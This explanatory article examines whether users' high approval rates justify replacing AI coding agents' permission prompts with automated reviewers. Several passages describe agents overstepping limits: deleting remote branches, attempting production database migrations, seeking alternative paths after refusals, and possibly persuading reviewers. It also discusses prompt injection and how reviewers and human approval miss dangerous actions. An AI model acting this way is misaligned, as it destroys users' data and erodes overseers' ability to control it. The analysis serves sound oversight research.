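# High approval rates as an argument for removing agent permission prompts

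## What is the argument from high approval rates?

The argument from high approval rates is that AI agents' requests for permission should be removed or replaced because users nearly always approve them. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files, fetch web pages or send messages through the software around it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro have usually stopped to ask the user for permission before many of these actions. Users nearly always say yes, and in 2026 both Anthropic and Amazon cited that fact when they introduced automated checks that answer most of these requests in the user's place.

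### A session with permission prompts

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes how Kiro used to handle a developer's request to fix a failing test. It paused for approval before running the tests, before editing the source file, and again before rerunning the tests. Suppose the test still fails, and the agent decides that old records in a database are the cause and asks to run a command that empties the database. Emptying a scratch copy on the developer's laptop would do no harm, but if the project's settings point to a database that the whole team uses, the approval prompt is the developer's one chance to notice before the data is deleted.

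Each of these four actions is a tool call, a single action that an agent submits for execution, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web request. The model proposes the tool call, and the program around the model can pause before carrying it out. A permission prompt is a request for the user to allow or refuse one specific action before the agent takes it. In an example from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the prompt consists of a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test` and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer yes, no, or yes without being asked again for that command. The approval rate is the share of permission prompts that users answer with yes. A developer who allows both test runs and the edit but refuses the deletion has an approval rate of 75 percent for the session.

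Answering "don't ask again" creates an allow rule, a setting that lets a named kind of action run without a prompt. In Claude Code, an allow rule for `npm test` normally carries over to later sessions on the same project, so neither test run would interrupt the developer again. Users can also write rules that always require a prompt or forbid an action, and these take precedence over allow rules.

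In bypass mode, the agent runs its actions without permission prompts, so the database is empty before the developer has seen the command. Kiro's version is called `trust-all-tools`, and in Codex, according to OpenAI, the user can set the approval policy to `never`. Claude Code keeps a few exceptions even in this mode. According to Anthropic's guide to its permission modes, a command the program recognises as deleting the user's home directory, for example, still triggers a prompt or a refusal by default. However, that check is for file-deletion commands and doesn't cover a command that empties a database.

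A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a design in which the operating system confines commands to the project's directory and approved servers, and the user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to reach anything else. The test runs and the edit would normally stay within those limits. A command aimed at a remote database would hit the network limit, but the sandbox wouldn't protect a database stored as a file in the project's directory.

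An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Kiro's reviewer allows actions it judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user when it cannot decide. The reviewer in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls auto mode, works from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the company withholds the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In the session above, the reviewer would have to judge whether the instruction to fix a failing test covers a command that empties a database.

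Emptying the team's database would be a dangerous action, one that could cause serious harm and that the user would refuse if they understood it. It would also be overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Overreach can be harmless or even welcome, as when an agent tidies a file nobody mentioned. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, taking more initiative than the user wanted, or it may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March 2026 it was not then seeing in practice.

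### The argument step by step

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Users approve nearly every permission prompt. This is an observation: the vendors' published rates lie between about 93 and 97 percent.
2. So either users are not really deciding, or the decisions are trivial. This is an inference.
3. So the prompts add delay and little safety. The delay is an observation; the claim about safety is an inference.
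4. So vendors should remove the prompts or replace them with something else. This is an inference too, and it also depends on a judgement about how much delay a given amount of safety is worth.

Vendors tend to accept two different explanations for the high approval rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but adds that a rate of 97 percent "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively". This second problem is usually called approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar prompts. Outside commentators have been blunter. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats the earlier figure of 93 percent as an admission that human approval is not working as a meaningful control.

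Both explanations can hold for one developer in one afternoon. The requests to run the tests were trivial, and a developer who has just approved them without much thought may approve the deletion the same way. Users may also approve requests without really deciding for reasons that have little to do with fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not what the commands will do to the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully may have no basis for a decision.

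Approval is also poor evidence of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Users who always say yes may therefore still want to be asked. For example, a developer under a deadline may approve the deletion despite very much wanting to be protected from it.

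The argument that prompts add little safety if users are not really deciding depends on a premise that Giri and Raina state outright. They write that approval prompts are valuable because they let users stop an action they did not expect, but that prompts "only add value when the decision is real". If nobody weighs the request, the prompt only interrupts the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that with the older default, users could not start a large task and walk away, because the agent would keep stopping for approval. One Kiro user complained that having to approve actions constantly on long tasks "kills momentum".

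OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, arguing that the friction of approval actively harms security. Frustrated users switch to full access, where the environment enforces no limits. Others write allow rules that are far too broad. The paper reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had let Codex run any command beginning with the word `python`. And some users approve commands they do not understand. If this is right, a product with many prompts could be less safe than one with few. But most of this argument can't be supported by the approval rate, which leaves out commands run under full access or covered by an allow rule because they trigger no prompt. Showing that prompts drive people to unsafe settings requires data about those settings.

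### Ask less often, ask nobody, or ask an automated reviewer

"Remove or replace the prompts" covers at least three proposals, and the approval rate supports them to different degrees.

The mildest proposal is to ask less often. If most approvals concern test runs and file listings, a user can put those behind allow rules or inside a sandbox and keep the prompt for deletions. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. Atomic Object's *Permission Fatigue Is a Security Risk*, a practitioner's account of setting up Claude Code, argues that once routine commands stop producing prompts, the remaining ones stand out and people start to read them. The proposal therefore assumes that users can make real decisions when there are few enough prompts. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that "always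 allow" settings widen what the agent may do without the user noticing, and that a sandbox protects only users who have configured it correctly. It also describes another way to reduce prompts, in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step.

In their own posts, the vendors warn against removing all review. Anthropic describes its bypass setting as "unsafe in most situations" and tells people to use it only in isolated environments. It tends to be users who decide to do without review. According to Giri and Raina, many turned on `trust-all-tools` after enough prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports of file problems it examined. Even if users refuse only three requests in a hundred, that justifies removing all review only if those refusals were worth less than the time the prompts took.

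Handing the question to an automated reviewer requires comparing the reviewer with the user. Users' approval rates don't show whether a model would have stopped the deletion. A high approval rate doesn't by itself disqualify a reviewer either. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests that reach it, and they count this in its favour. The reviewer's value depends on which requests make up the remaining one percent. According to Anthropic, the comparison also depends on the user. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who has been running in bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand. Even so, auto mode is now the built-in default for both kinds of user in interactive sessions in the terminal version of Claude Code.

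Products often combine these proposals. GitHub (2026) offers an "assisted" setting for its Copilot agent, in which a model approves requests that are clearly safe and the user decides the rest. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of each action by a person, automated review, and user-written rules as three separate conditions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to repeated prompts was often an automated reviewer over which users had little or no control.

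### Two replies

A defender of permission prompts can accept the observed approval rate and still reject the conclusion. Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts and spends five seconds on each, or about 83 minutes in total. The developer approves 999 of them and refuses one, a request to empty the team's database, which saves the team two days of rebuilding. The approval rate is 99.9 percent, but the prompts saved far more time than they took. These numbers are only an illustration, but agents have attempted similarly destructive actions. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted migrations, which change how a database stores its data, against a production database. Refusing permission for these actions would have prevented them.

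This reply does not require users to study every prompt. A developer who approves test runs on sight may still stop at the word "delete". Claude Code's default behaviour is consistent with this reasoning, since it interrupts a recognised attempt to delete the home directory even for users who have asked for no interruptions. Proponents of removal answer that the 999 harmless requests cause the user to miss the harmful one. The two sides therefore disagree about how often users refuse the rare dangerous request and how much harm each refusal prevents, neither of which the approval rate measures.

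The other reply concerns requests that never reach the user. If a manager reviews every expense claim at a company and approves 99 percent of them, the review isn't necessarily a formality. Employees may be holding back dubious claims because they know somebody will check, and they might submit those claims if the company stopped requiring approval.

Permission prompts could work in the same way. An agent that expects the developer to see its next command might delete only the stale records, make a backup first, or ask whose database it is. The developer would approve any of these, which would raise the approval rate. Attackers and vendors may also adjust. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page has to consider that someone will see the resulting command, and a vendor has a reason to train its agents not to make requests that users refuse. In its strongest form, the reply is that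 an effective deterrent would produce a high approval rate, so the rate measured with prompts in place doesn't show what agents would do without them.

The reply succeeds only if an agent's requests depend on who will see them, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Trębacz and colleagues note that pressure to complete a task can lead an agent to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, and *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents look for alternative paths after a user refuses permission. Such an agent might respond to the prospect of a prompt by choosing a command that looks more innocent but isn't necessarily safer. If agents do hold back when they expect scrutiny, they might also hold back for an automated reviewer, in which case deterrence is a strong objection to having no reviewer but a much weaker one to changing the reviewer.

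## What approval rates have vendors published, and what do they count?

In 2026, Anthropic and Amazon published three human approval rates for coding agents, each in a post that introduced or promoted an automated reviewer.

| Product | Date | Approval rate | Sample | Product change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 25 March 2026 | 93% | Unstated | Auto mode as an option |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 7 August 2026 | 97% | Unstated | Auto mode as the default on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
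| Kiro (Amazon) | 10 November 2026 | 97.1% | One week of interactive command-line sessions | "Approve for me", off by default |

Anthropic gave the first figure in passing, in its March post on how auto mode works. Comparing sandboxes, bypass mode and manual prompts, it wrote of the prompts that "in practice users accept 93% of them anyway". Auto mode was then an opt-in research preview for Team customers. In a May post about containing agents, Anthropic gave the rate as "roughly 93%" and attributed it to telemetry, the usage data the program sends back to the company. Neither post includes the number of users, the number of prompts or the period.

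By August, Anthropic was using the approval rate to support changing the default for new users. Its comparison of manual and automated review opened with the statement that "users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code", again without giving a sample or a period. From 14 August, new sessions on the affected plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default.

By late September, auto mode was the general default, as Aleinikov noted in *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider. Scripted runs still start with manual approval, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on Pro,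 Max and Team plans.

Amazon described its sample more precisely. Giri and Raina report a 97.1 percent approval rate for interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version during one week. They don't give the number of sessions, and their source, "internal data", could mean data from Amazon's staff or customer data that Amazon holds. The rate is nearly the same as Anthropic's, but Amazon used it to support a much smaller change, because Kiro's reviewer is off by default.

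Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests, so the figure OpenAI published is not a fourth human approval rate. They appear to have tested the reviewer on requests that users had already approved, so the figure can't show how many requests users refused.

No human approval rate appears to be public for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's VS Code, Google's coding agents or Cursor. GitHub (2026) cited none when it introduced the Bypass Approvals and Autopilot settings in the notes on its March releases. The code editor Zed records whether users accept or reject the edits an agent suggests, according to the company's *Agent Metrics*. This differs from answering a permission prompt because the user is judging work the agent has already done.

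### Actions that never produce a prompt

An approval rate covers only the tool calls that prompt a user for permission, and most don't. Kiro prompted users before 15.8 percent of tool calls. Out of every 1,000 calls, users approved about 153, refused about 5, and saw no prompt for the other 842.

If Kiro had asked about all 1,000 calls and users had still refused only five, the approval rate would have been 99.5 percent. Skipping prompts for harmless actions therefore lowers the approval rate, and a vendor could raise its rate by asking about more of them. Claude Code also skips many such prompts. It reads files and runs commands it recognises as safe, such as `echo` and `cat`, without asking.

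Users remove more prompts by writing allow rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for Bash, the tool that runs shell commands. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow any command that starts with an interpreter such as `python`, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. In the second, about 24 percent of active users have a broad rule.

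Allow rules can raise or lower the approval rate. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts, 40 of them for test runs, and refuses three of the others. An allow rule for the tests leaves 60 prompts and the same three refusals, so the approval rate falls from 97 to 95 percent. If the developer instead allows all Python commands, which account for 40 of the prompts and two of the three refusals, one refusal remains in 60 prompts and the approval rate rises to 98.3 percent, although the developer can no longer stop the kind of command they refused most often.

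Approval rates exclude sessions run in bypass mode. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and Giri and Raina report that 13.4 percent of Kiro sessions began with `trust-all-tools` on. If the people in Claude Code's bypass sessions would have approved every request, including those sessions would raise the rate from 97 percent to about 97.8 percent. If they would have refused one request in ten, perhaps because they give the agent riskier work, the rate would fall to about 95.3 percent. Both calculations assume that every session would produce the same number of prompts, which is unlikely if people use bypass mode for their longest tasks.

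Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users have used bypass mode or answered "don't ask again" to a Bash prompt. This figure is hard to interpret because a user who once stopped Claude Code from asking about `npm test` counts the same as one who works in bypass mode every day.

New users probably also answer a disproportionate share of the prompts. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's account of a February 2026 Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users grant it more autonomy. This too could move the approval rate in either direction, since new users may refuse a command because it looks unfamiliar, or approve it because they can't tell what it does.

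Some destructive actions run without a prompt even when the user has changed no settings, so they can't lower the approval rate even if the user would have rejected them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined destructive tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. It paired these tools with 25 applications and found that in 60.7 percent of the pairs, neither the application nor the tool's server required the user's approval. This percentage gives each application equal weight, so it doesn't show how often users encounter such pairs.

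Approval rates are hard to compare between products because each has its own triggers for a prompt. Codex requests approval when a command needs to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 720 such requests in 10,000 actions, or 7.2 percent, which is less than half of Kiro's share. Products also differ in the responses they allow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* documents that some software lets the user edit an action before approving it. A user who corrects a file path and then approves has objected to the original request, but a simple count might record only an approval.

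The published rates appear to pool all users' prompts, which gives the heaviest users the most weight. If one developer approves 1,000 prompts in a row and ten others each approve seven out of ten, the pooled approval rate is 97.3 percent, even though ten of the eleven developers refuse 30 percent of their prompts.

### Why Claude Code's rate may have risen

Anthropic's published approval rate rose from 93% to 97% between March and August, which means the share of prompts that users refused fell by more than half. Anthropic hasn't explained the change, and the published data fit several explanations.

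The simplest explanation is that the two figures cover different things. Without samples or dates, readers can't tell whether Anthropic counted the same kinds of users and prompts both times. The rate could have changed even if no user behaved differently.

The agent may also have improved. Anthropic launched auto mode with its Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models, and by August it was promoting Opus 5 for long tasks. If newer models propose fewer commands that users dislike, users would refuse less often. Users may instead have become less attentive after several more months of prompts, which would fit Anthropic's account of approval fatigue. Or they may approve quickly because they have watched the agent work and come to trust it, which would be a better reason than inattention.

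The approval rate also depends on which users were still answering prompts. Auto mode became an option in March, and some users presumably switched to it. Their switching would have lowered the rate if they were mostly people who approved everything, but if they had large, ambitious tasks, it may have raised the rate by removing the requests most likely to be refused.

Allow rules also became more common over the same months. If the growth Anthropic reports was steady, the share of users with a Bash rule rose by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points between late March and June. Narrow rules for routine commands would have lowered the approval rate, so they can't explain its rise, but broad rules could have raised it. To narrow down the possible explanations, Anthropic would need to publish approval rates for the same users in both periods, or separate rates for each model.

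### Why do users reject plans so much more often?

According to Anthropic's August post, users refuse 3 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans. In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally doesn't edit source files until the user approves. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely than commands.

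The contrast counts against one explanation of the high approval rate, that Claude Code's users approve whatever appears on the screen. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions containing almost two million tool calls, provides some independent evidence that users step in at the planning stage. The call Claude Code uses to hand over a plan made up 0.1 percent of all tool calls but 14.7 percent of the last calls before an agent finished its turn. The study concludes that users often interrupt between planning and execution, though these percentages don't show how many of the users objected to the plan.

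However, a user can reject many plans and few commands without being careless about the commands, because reviewing a plan means judging whether the agent has chosen the right way to do the whole job. To reject a plan in Claude Code, the user selects "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change. A developer might do this because the plan is dangerous, but also to request ordinary revisions, such as adding a missing test or putting a function in a different file. If users eventually approved every plan, a rejection rate of 39 percent would mean about two rejected drafts for every three approved plans.

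A plan also combines many decisions into one. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and the user has a 3 percent chance of objecting to each, independently of the others. The chance that they object to none is 0.97^16, or about 61 percent, so they would reject about 39 percent of such plans. Real objections aren't independent, and nobody has published the number of steps in a typical plan. But the calculation shows that a user who applied the same care to every step could produce both of Anthropic's figures.

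Reviewing a plan may itself reduce later refusals. A developer who has rejected a proposal to rebuild the database and approved a smaller fix has settled the main disagreement before the agent asks to run anything, and will expect most of the commands that follow. People who choose plan mode may also have larger tasks or stronger opinions about how to do them, so the two percentages may partly reflect different users and different work.

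To tell whether users are careless about commands, researchers need to know how often people approve a command they would have refused if they had understood it. Anthropic's experiment, which gave each paid tester one planted dangerous command, addresses this more directly than the contrast with plans does.

### What the vendors haven't published, and what they gain

Neither company has broken its approval rate down by type of action. A rate of 97 percent could combine 99 percent approval of file edits with 80 percent approval of deletions, or both could be 97 percent. The companies also haven't published how long users take to answer. Half a second is too short to read a long command, but 20 seconds would suggest that the user at least looked at it. Giri and Raina report a median time of less than a second for Kiro's automated reviewer, but they give no equivalent for people.

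The reasons for refusals are missing too. Some of the three in 100 may have prevented damage, and others may only have redirected an agent that was about to run the wrong test. Users might also refuse a harmless command because they would rather run it themselves.

These gaps matter more because the companies that hold the data benefit when agents run longer without stopping. Anthropic says auto mode makes models such as Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours. Trębacz and colleagues write that a personal team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for authorisation. Customers who pay by usage also pay more when an agent does more work. Both companies chose which figures to release alongside a product they wanted people to adopt, and outsiders can't check the underlying logs. The vendors' interest doesn't make the approval rates wrong, and Anthropic has published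 some awkward details, such as how many of its users have written very broad allow rules.

Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a shared codebase. It attributes the difference to auto mode reducing users' work. However, the people who adopted auto mode may already have been the heaviest users of Claude Code, and Anthropic doesn't report how many pull requests they shipped before they switched. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the pull requests, or how many the team later had to undo.

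## What can an approval rate show about a prompt?

An approval rate depends on how many of the requests are dangerous, how often the reviewer refuses the dangerous ones, and how often the reviewer refuses the harmless ones. The base rate, p, is the share of requests that are dangerous. The detection rate, d, is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate, f, is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. The reviewer can be a person or a model. The approval rate, A, is then:

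A = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

The first term covers the harmless requests. They make up 1 − p of the total, and the reviewer approves 1 − f of them. The second term covers the share 1 − d of dangerous requests that the reviewer misses. "Harmless" here means only that a request isn't dangerous, so a user who sensibly refuses a command because it would run the wrong test still adds to the false refusal rate.

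### Different users with the same approval rate

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3 percent of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 requests, 10 are dangerous and 9,990 are harmless, and users approve about 9,690 of the harmless ones. A user who refuses all ten dangerous requests has an approval rate of 96.9 percent, while a user who approves all ten has a rate of 97.0 percent. Their rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points, even though the first user prevents every dangerous action and the second prevents none.

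Going from no detection to perfect detection lowers the approval rate by exactly p, the share of requests that are dangerous. When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on how often users refuse harmless ones. Claude Code's approval rate rose from 93 to 97 percent. If one in 1,000 requests was dangerous throughout, worse detection could explain at most 0.1 of those four percentage points. The rest would have to come from users refusing fewer harmless requests.

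But the vendors published their approval rates without reporting what share of requests were dangerous, and one in 1,000 is only an assumption. If 2.5 percent of requests are dangerous, a user who refuses all of them and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones approves about 97 percent of requests. If 5 percent are dangerous, a user who refuses half of them and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones has the same approval rate.

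| Base rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | False refusal rate (f) | Approval rate (A) | Dangerous requests refused, per 10,000 | Dangerous requests approved, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 3% | 96.90% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 3% | 97.00% | 0 | 10 |
| 2.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 97.01% | 250 | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 97.03% | 250 | 250 |

The formula has three unknowns, so one observed approval rate can't determine them all. Even a user who never reads a prompt could produce the observed rate. If that user refuses 3 percent of requests at random, d and f are both 3 percent, and the approval rate is 97 percent whatever the base rate.

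An overall approval rate can also hide how a developer responds to a particular kind of request. Suppose two developers each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 990 concern routine actions and 10 concern deletions. The first approves 970 of the routine requests and refuses every deletion. The second approves 960 of the routine requests and all ten deletions. Both have an approval rate of 97 percent.

### What a rate of 97 percent does establish

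The approval rate sets an upper limit on how often prompts stopped a dangerous action, although it can't reveal the detection rate. A prompt stops an action only if the user refuses, so the share of prompts that stopped a dangerous action (p × d) can't exceed the share that users refused (1 − A). At an approval rate of 97 percent, at most 3 percent of prompts stopped a dangerous action. In 97 cases out of 100, the user spent time on a prompt and the action went ahead anyway.

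A high approval rate supports the vendors' complaint about delay and rules out the idea that prompts routinely catch dangerous actions. But it sets only an upper limit on how many they catch, and that limit is high. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day could be stopping as many as three dangerous actions every two days, which would make permission prompts extremely valuable. The true number is probably far lower, but the approval rate doesn't show how much lower. The limit also excludes any dangerous requests that agents never make because they expect a prompt.

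A high approval rate also shows that users rarely block harmless work. Unless dangerous requests are common, users who approve 97 percent of requests can't be refusing much more than 3 percent of the harmless ones.

### Automated reviewers approve even more

A high approval rate doesn't show that a check is worthless. The automated reviewers that vendors offer in place of prompts approve an even larger share of requests than users do, and nobody concludes from this that the reviewers are useless. Anthropic ran its reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4 percent of them. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives.

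The companies instead judge their reviewers by how well they detect actions that should be blocked. Trębacz and colleagues list the approval rate as a measure of usability and assess safety separately, by the share of dangerous test cases that the reviewer refuses. They used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that its reviewer missed 17 percent of a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

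The formula shows why these tests are needed. If one tool call in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer blocks 0.4 percent of harmless calls, a reviewer that misses 17 percent of dangerous calls allows 99.52 percent of all calls. A broken reviewer that misses every dangerous call allows 99.60 percent, so a company that looked only at the approval rate would struggle to notice the failure. For consistency, users should also be judged by how many dangerous requests they refuse.

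The vendors reasonably reply that approval fatigue affects people but not programs, so a high approval rate is more worrying when a person is approving. On this view the rate is only a symptom, and the case for automated review rests on direct tests of attention. Anthropic argues this way in its August post, which follows the 97 percent rate with an experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands. Anthropic couldn't make this reply in March, when it published the 93 percent figure with tests of its reviewer but none of its users.

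How strongly a high approval rate suggests inattention depends on how often attentive users would approve the same requests. If developers who read every request carefully would refuse 10 percent of them, a 97 percent approval rate is good evidence that many users aren't reading, but it is no evidence of inattention if careful developers would refuse only 3 percent. A vendor could measure this by asking a group of developers to study each request before answering, then comparing their approval rate with that of ordinary users on the same requests. Without that comparison, the argument has to rest on direct tests of attention. A detection rate of 13.6 percent would be just as worrying if users approved only 80 percent of prompts.

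### How to measure the detection rate

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of human oversight should measure detection, among other outcomes, and not just record that an approval step exists. Researchers can measure detection by planting test requests, timing users' answers, or having experts grade a sample of real decisions.

Planting dangerous requests is the most direct way to measure detection. The researcher knows which requests are dangerous, so the detection rate is the share of them that users refuse. Planting also helps because dangerous requests are rare. If one in 1,000 real prompts is dangerous, a researcher would have to follow about a million prompts to observe 1,000 dangerous requests, and then work out which ones they were. Planting one in each of 1,000 sessions produces the same number.

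However, the result applies only to the kind of request the researcher planted and the setting in which people saw it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who had to approve every action allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching requests they saw. They refused about 60 percent, more than four times the share refused in Anthropic's experiment. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and requests differed and overreach isn't necessarily dangerous. But they suggest that users' detection rate varies too much for a vendor to measure it once and apply it everywhere.

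Answer times are easier to collect, since the software can log them for every prompt. They can reveal users who didn't read a request, but not whether the others understood it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, found that participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The study concludes that activity, confidence or a correct final result is not enough on its own to show whether someone is really overseeing an agent.

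In expert grading, graders review a sample of users' real approvals and refusals, along with the user's instructions and the effects of each command, and judge which requests were dangerous. Suppose users approve 9,700 of 10,000 requests, and graders find 20 dangerous requests among the approvals and 30 among the 300 refusals. The base rate of dangerous requests is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 percent. Users caught 30 of those 50, a detection rate of 60 percent, and refused 270 of the 9,950 safe requests, a false refusal rate of 2.7 percent. If graders had found 270 dangerous requests among the approvals instead of 20, the detection rate would have been 10 percent, with no change in the approval rate.

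With 20 dangerous requests in 9,700 approvals, a random sample of 500 would contain only about one, so graders would need a very large sample or one that concentrates on risky commands such as deletions. Graders also have to guess what the user would have wanted. For example, a command that empties a database looks dangerous to a grader who doesn't know that the developer was about to discard the database. Anthropic has had a model do similar grading, but only on whole sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so the results can't show what share of ordinary approvals were mistakes.

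### How researchers graded doctors' responses to drug alerts

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem since the early 2000s. When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may warn of a possible drug interaction, a dose that is too high, or a patient's allergy or poor kidney function. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Overriding an alert corresponds to approving a permission prompt, because in both cases the action goes ahead.

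The rates at which doctors override drug alerts look similar to approval rates for permission prompts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. The comparison is inexact because a drug alert appears when a rule has found a possible problem, while many permission prompts appear before ordinary commands. Doctors are also defending their own decision, whereas users are judging an agent's proposal.

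Many of these studies went on to ask whether the overrides were justified. Pharmacists or doctors compared them with treatment guidelines and the patient's records, and classed each one as appropriate or inappropriate. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. Where studies measured agreement between graders, it was high, with kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

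Two kinds of alert can have nearly the same override rate even when one is overridden inappropriately far more often. In one intensive care study in Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 97.1 percent of alerts about kidney function and 96.8 percent of alerts about doses. Graders judged 87.5 percent of the kidney overrides appropriate, but only 43.9 percent of the dose overrides. If the graded samples were representative, doctors inappropriately overrode about 121 of every 1,000 kidney alerts and about 543 of every 1,000 dose alerts.

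In the same study, overrides graded inappropriate were also followed by more actual or potential adverse drug events, 16.5 per 100 overridden alerts compared with 2.74 for those graded appropriate. Doctors overrode 88.5 percent of alerts overall, but only 2.3 percent of the alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients. The overall rate does not show this exception, which is as extreme as that of the developer who refuses every deletion.

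A higher override rate can accompany better decisions. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78.2 percent of kidney alerts, compared with 97.1 percent in intensive care. Yet graders judged only 29.4 percent of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. The settings and drugs differed, so this doesn't show that intensive-care doctors were more careful, but ranking the two groups by override rate would put them in the wrong order.

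Some of this research supports the people who override alerts. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The vast majority of the overrides were clinically appropriate and caused no harm. A defender of permission prompts could cite this as evidence that experts can approve almost every time and still be exercising judgement. But here too, the pooled figure combines very different rates. In Poly and colleagues' breakdown of the same study, 94 percent of allergy alert overrides were appropriate, compared with 27 percent for kidney alerts.

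Graders also found that they couldn't rely on the reasons doctors selected for overriding warnings. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices, and judged 68.2 percent appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate cases, the doctor had selected "will monitor as recommended" as the reason. According to the patients' records, the monitoring took place in only 35.5 percent of those cases. If a coding agent asked users to give a reason for each approval, the reasons might be no more reliable.

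Refusals can mislead as well. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many doctors who appeared to accept an alert later ordered the same drug again. The study counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A developer might likewise refuse a command, ask the agent to explain it, and approve the same command a minute later. A vendor that counts both answers will record one refusal even though the command ran.

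Despite this work, medical researchers still often seem to treat measures such as override rates as proxies for alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, which examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one review defined how to measure fatigue, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested this measure.

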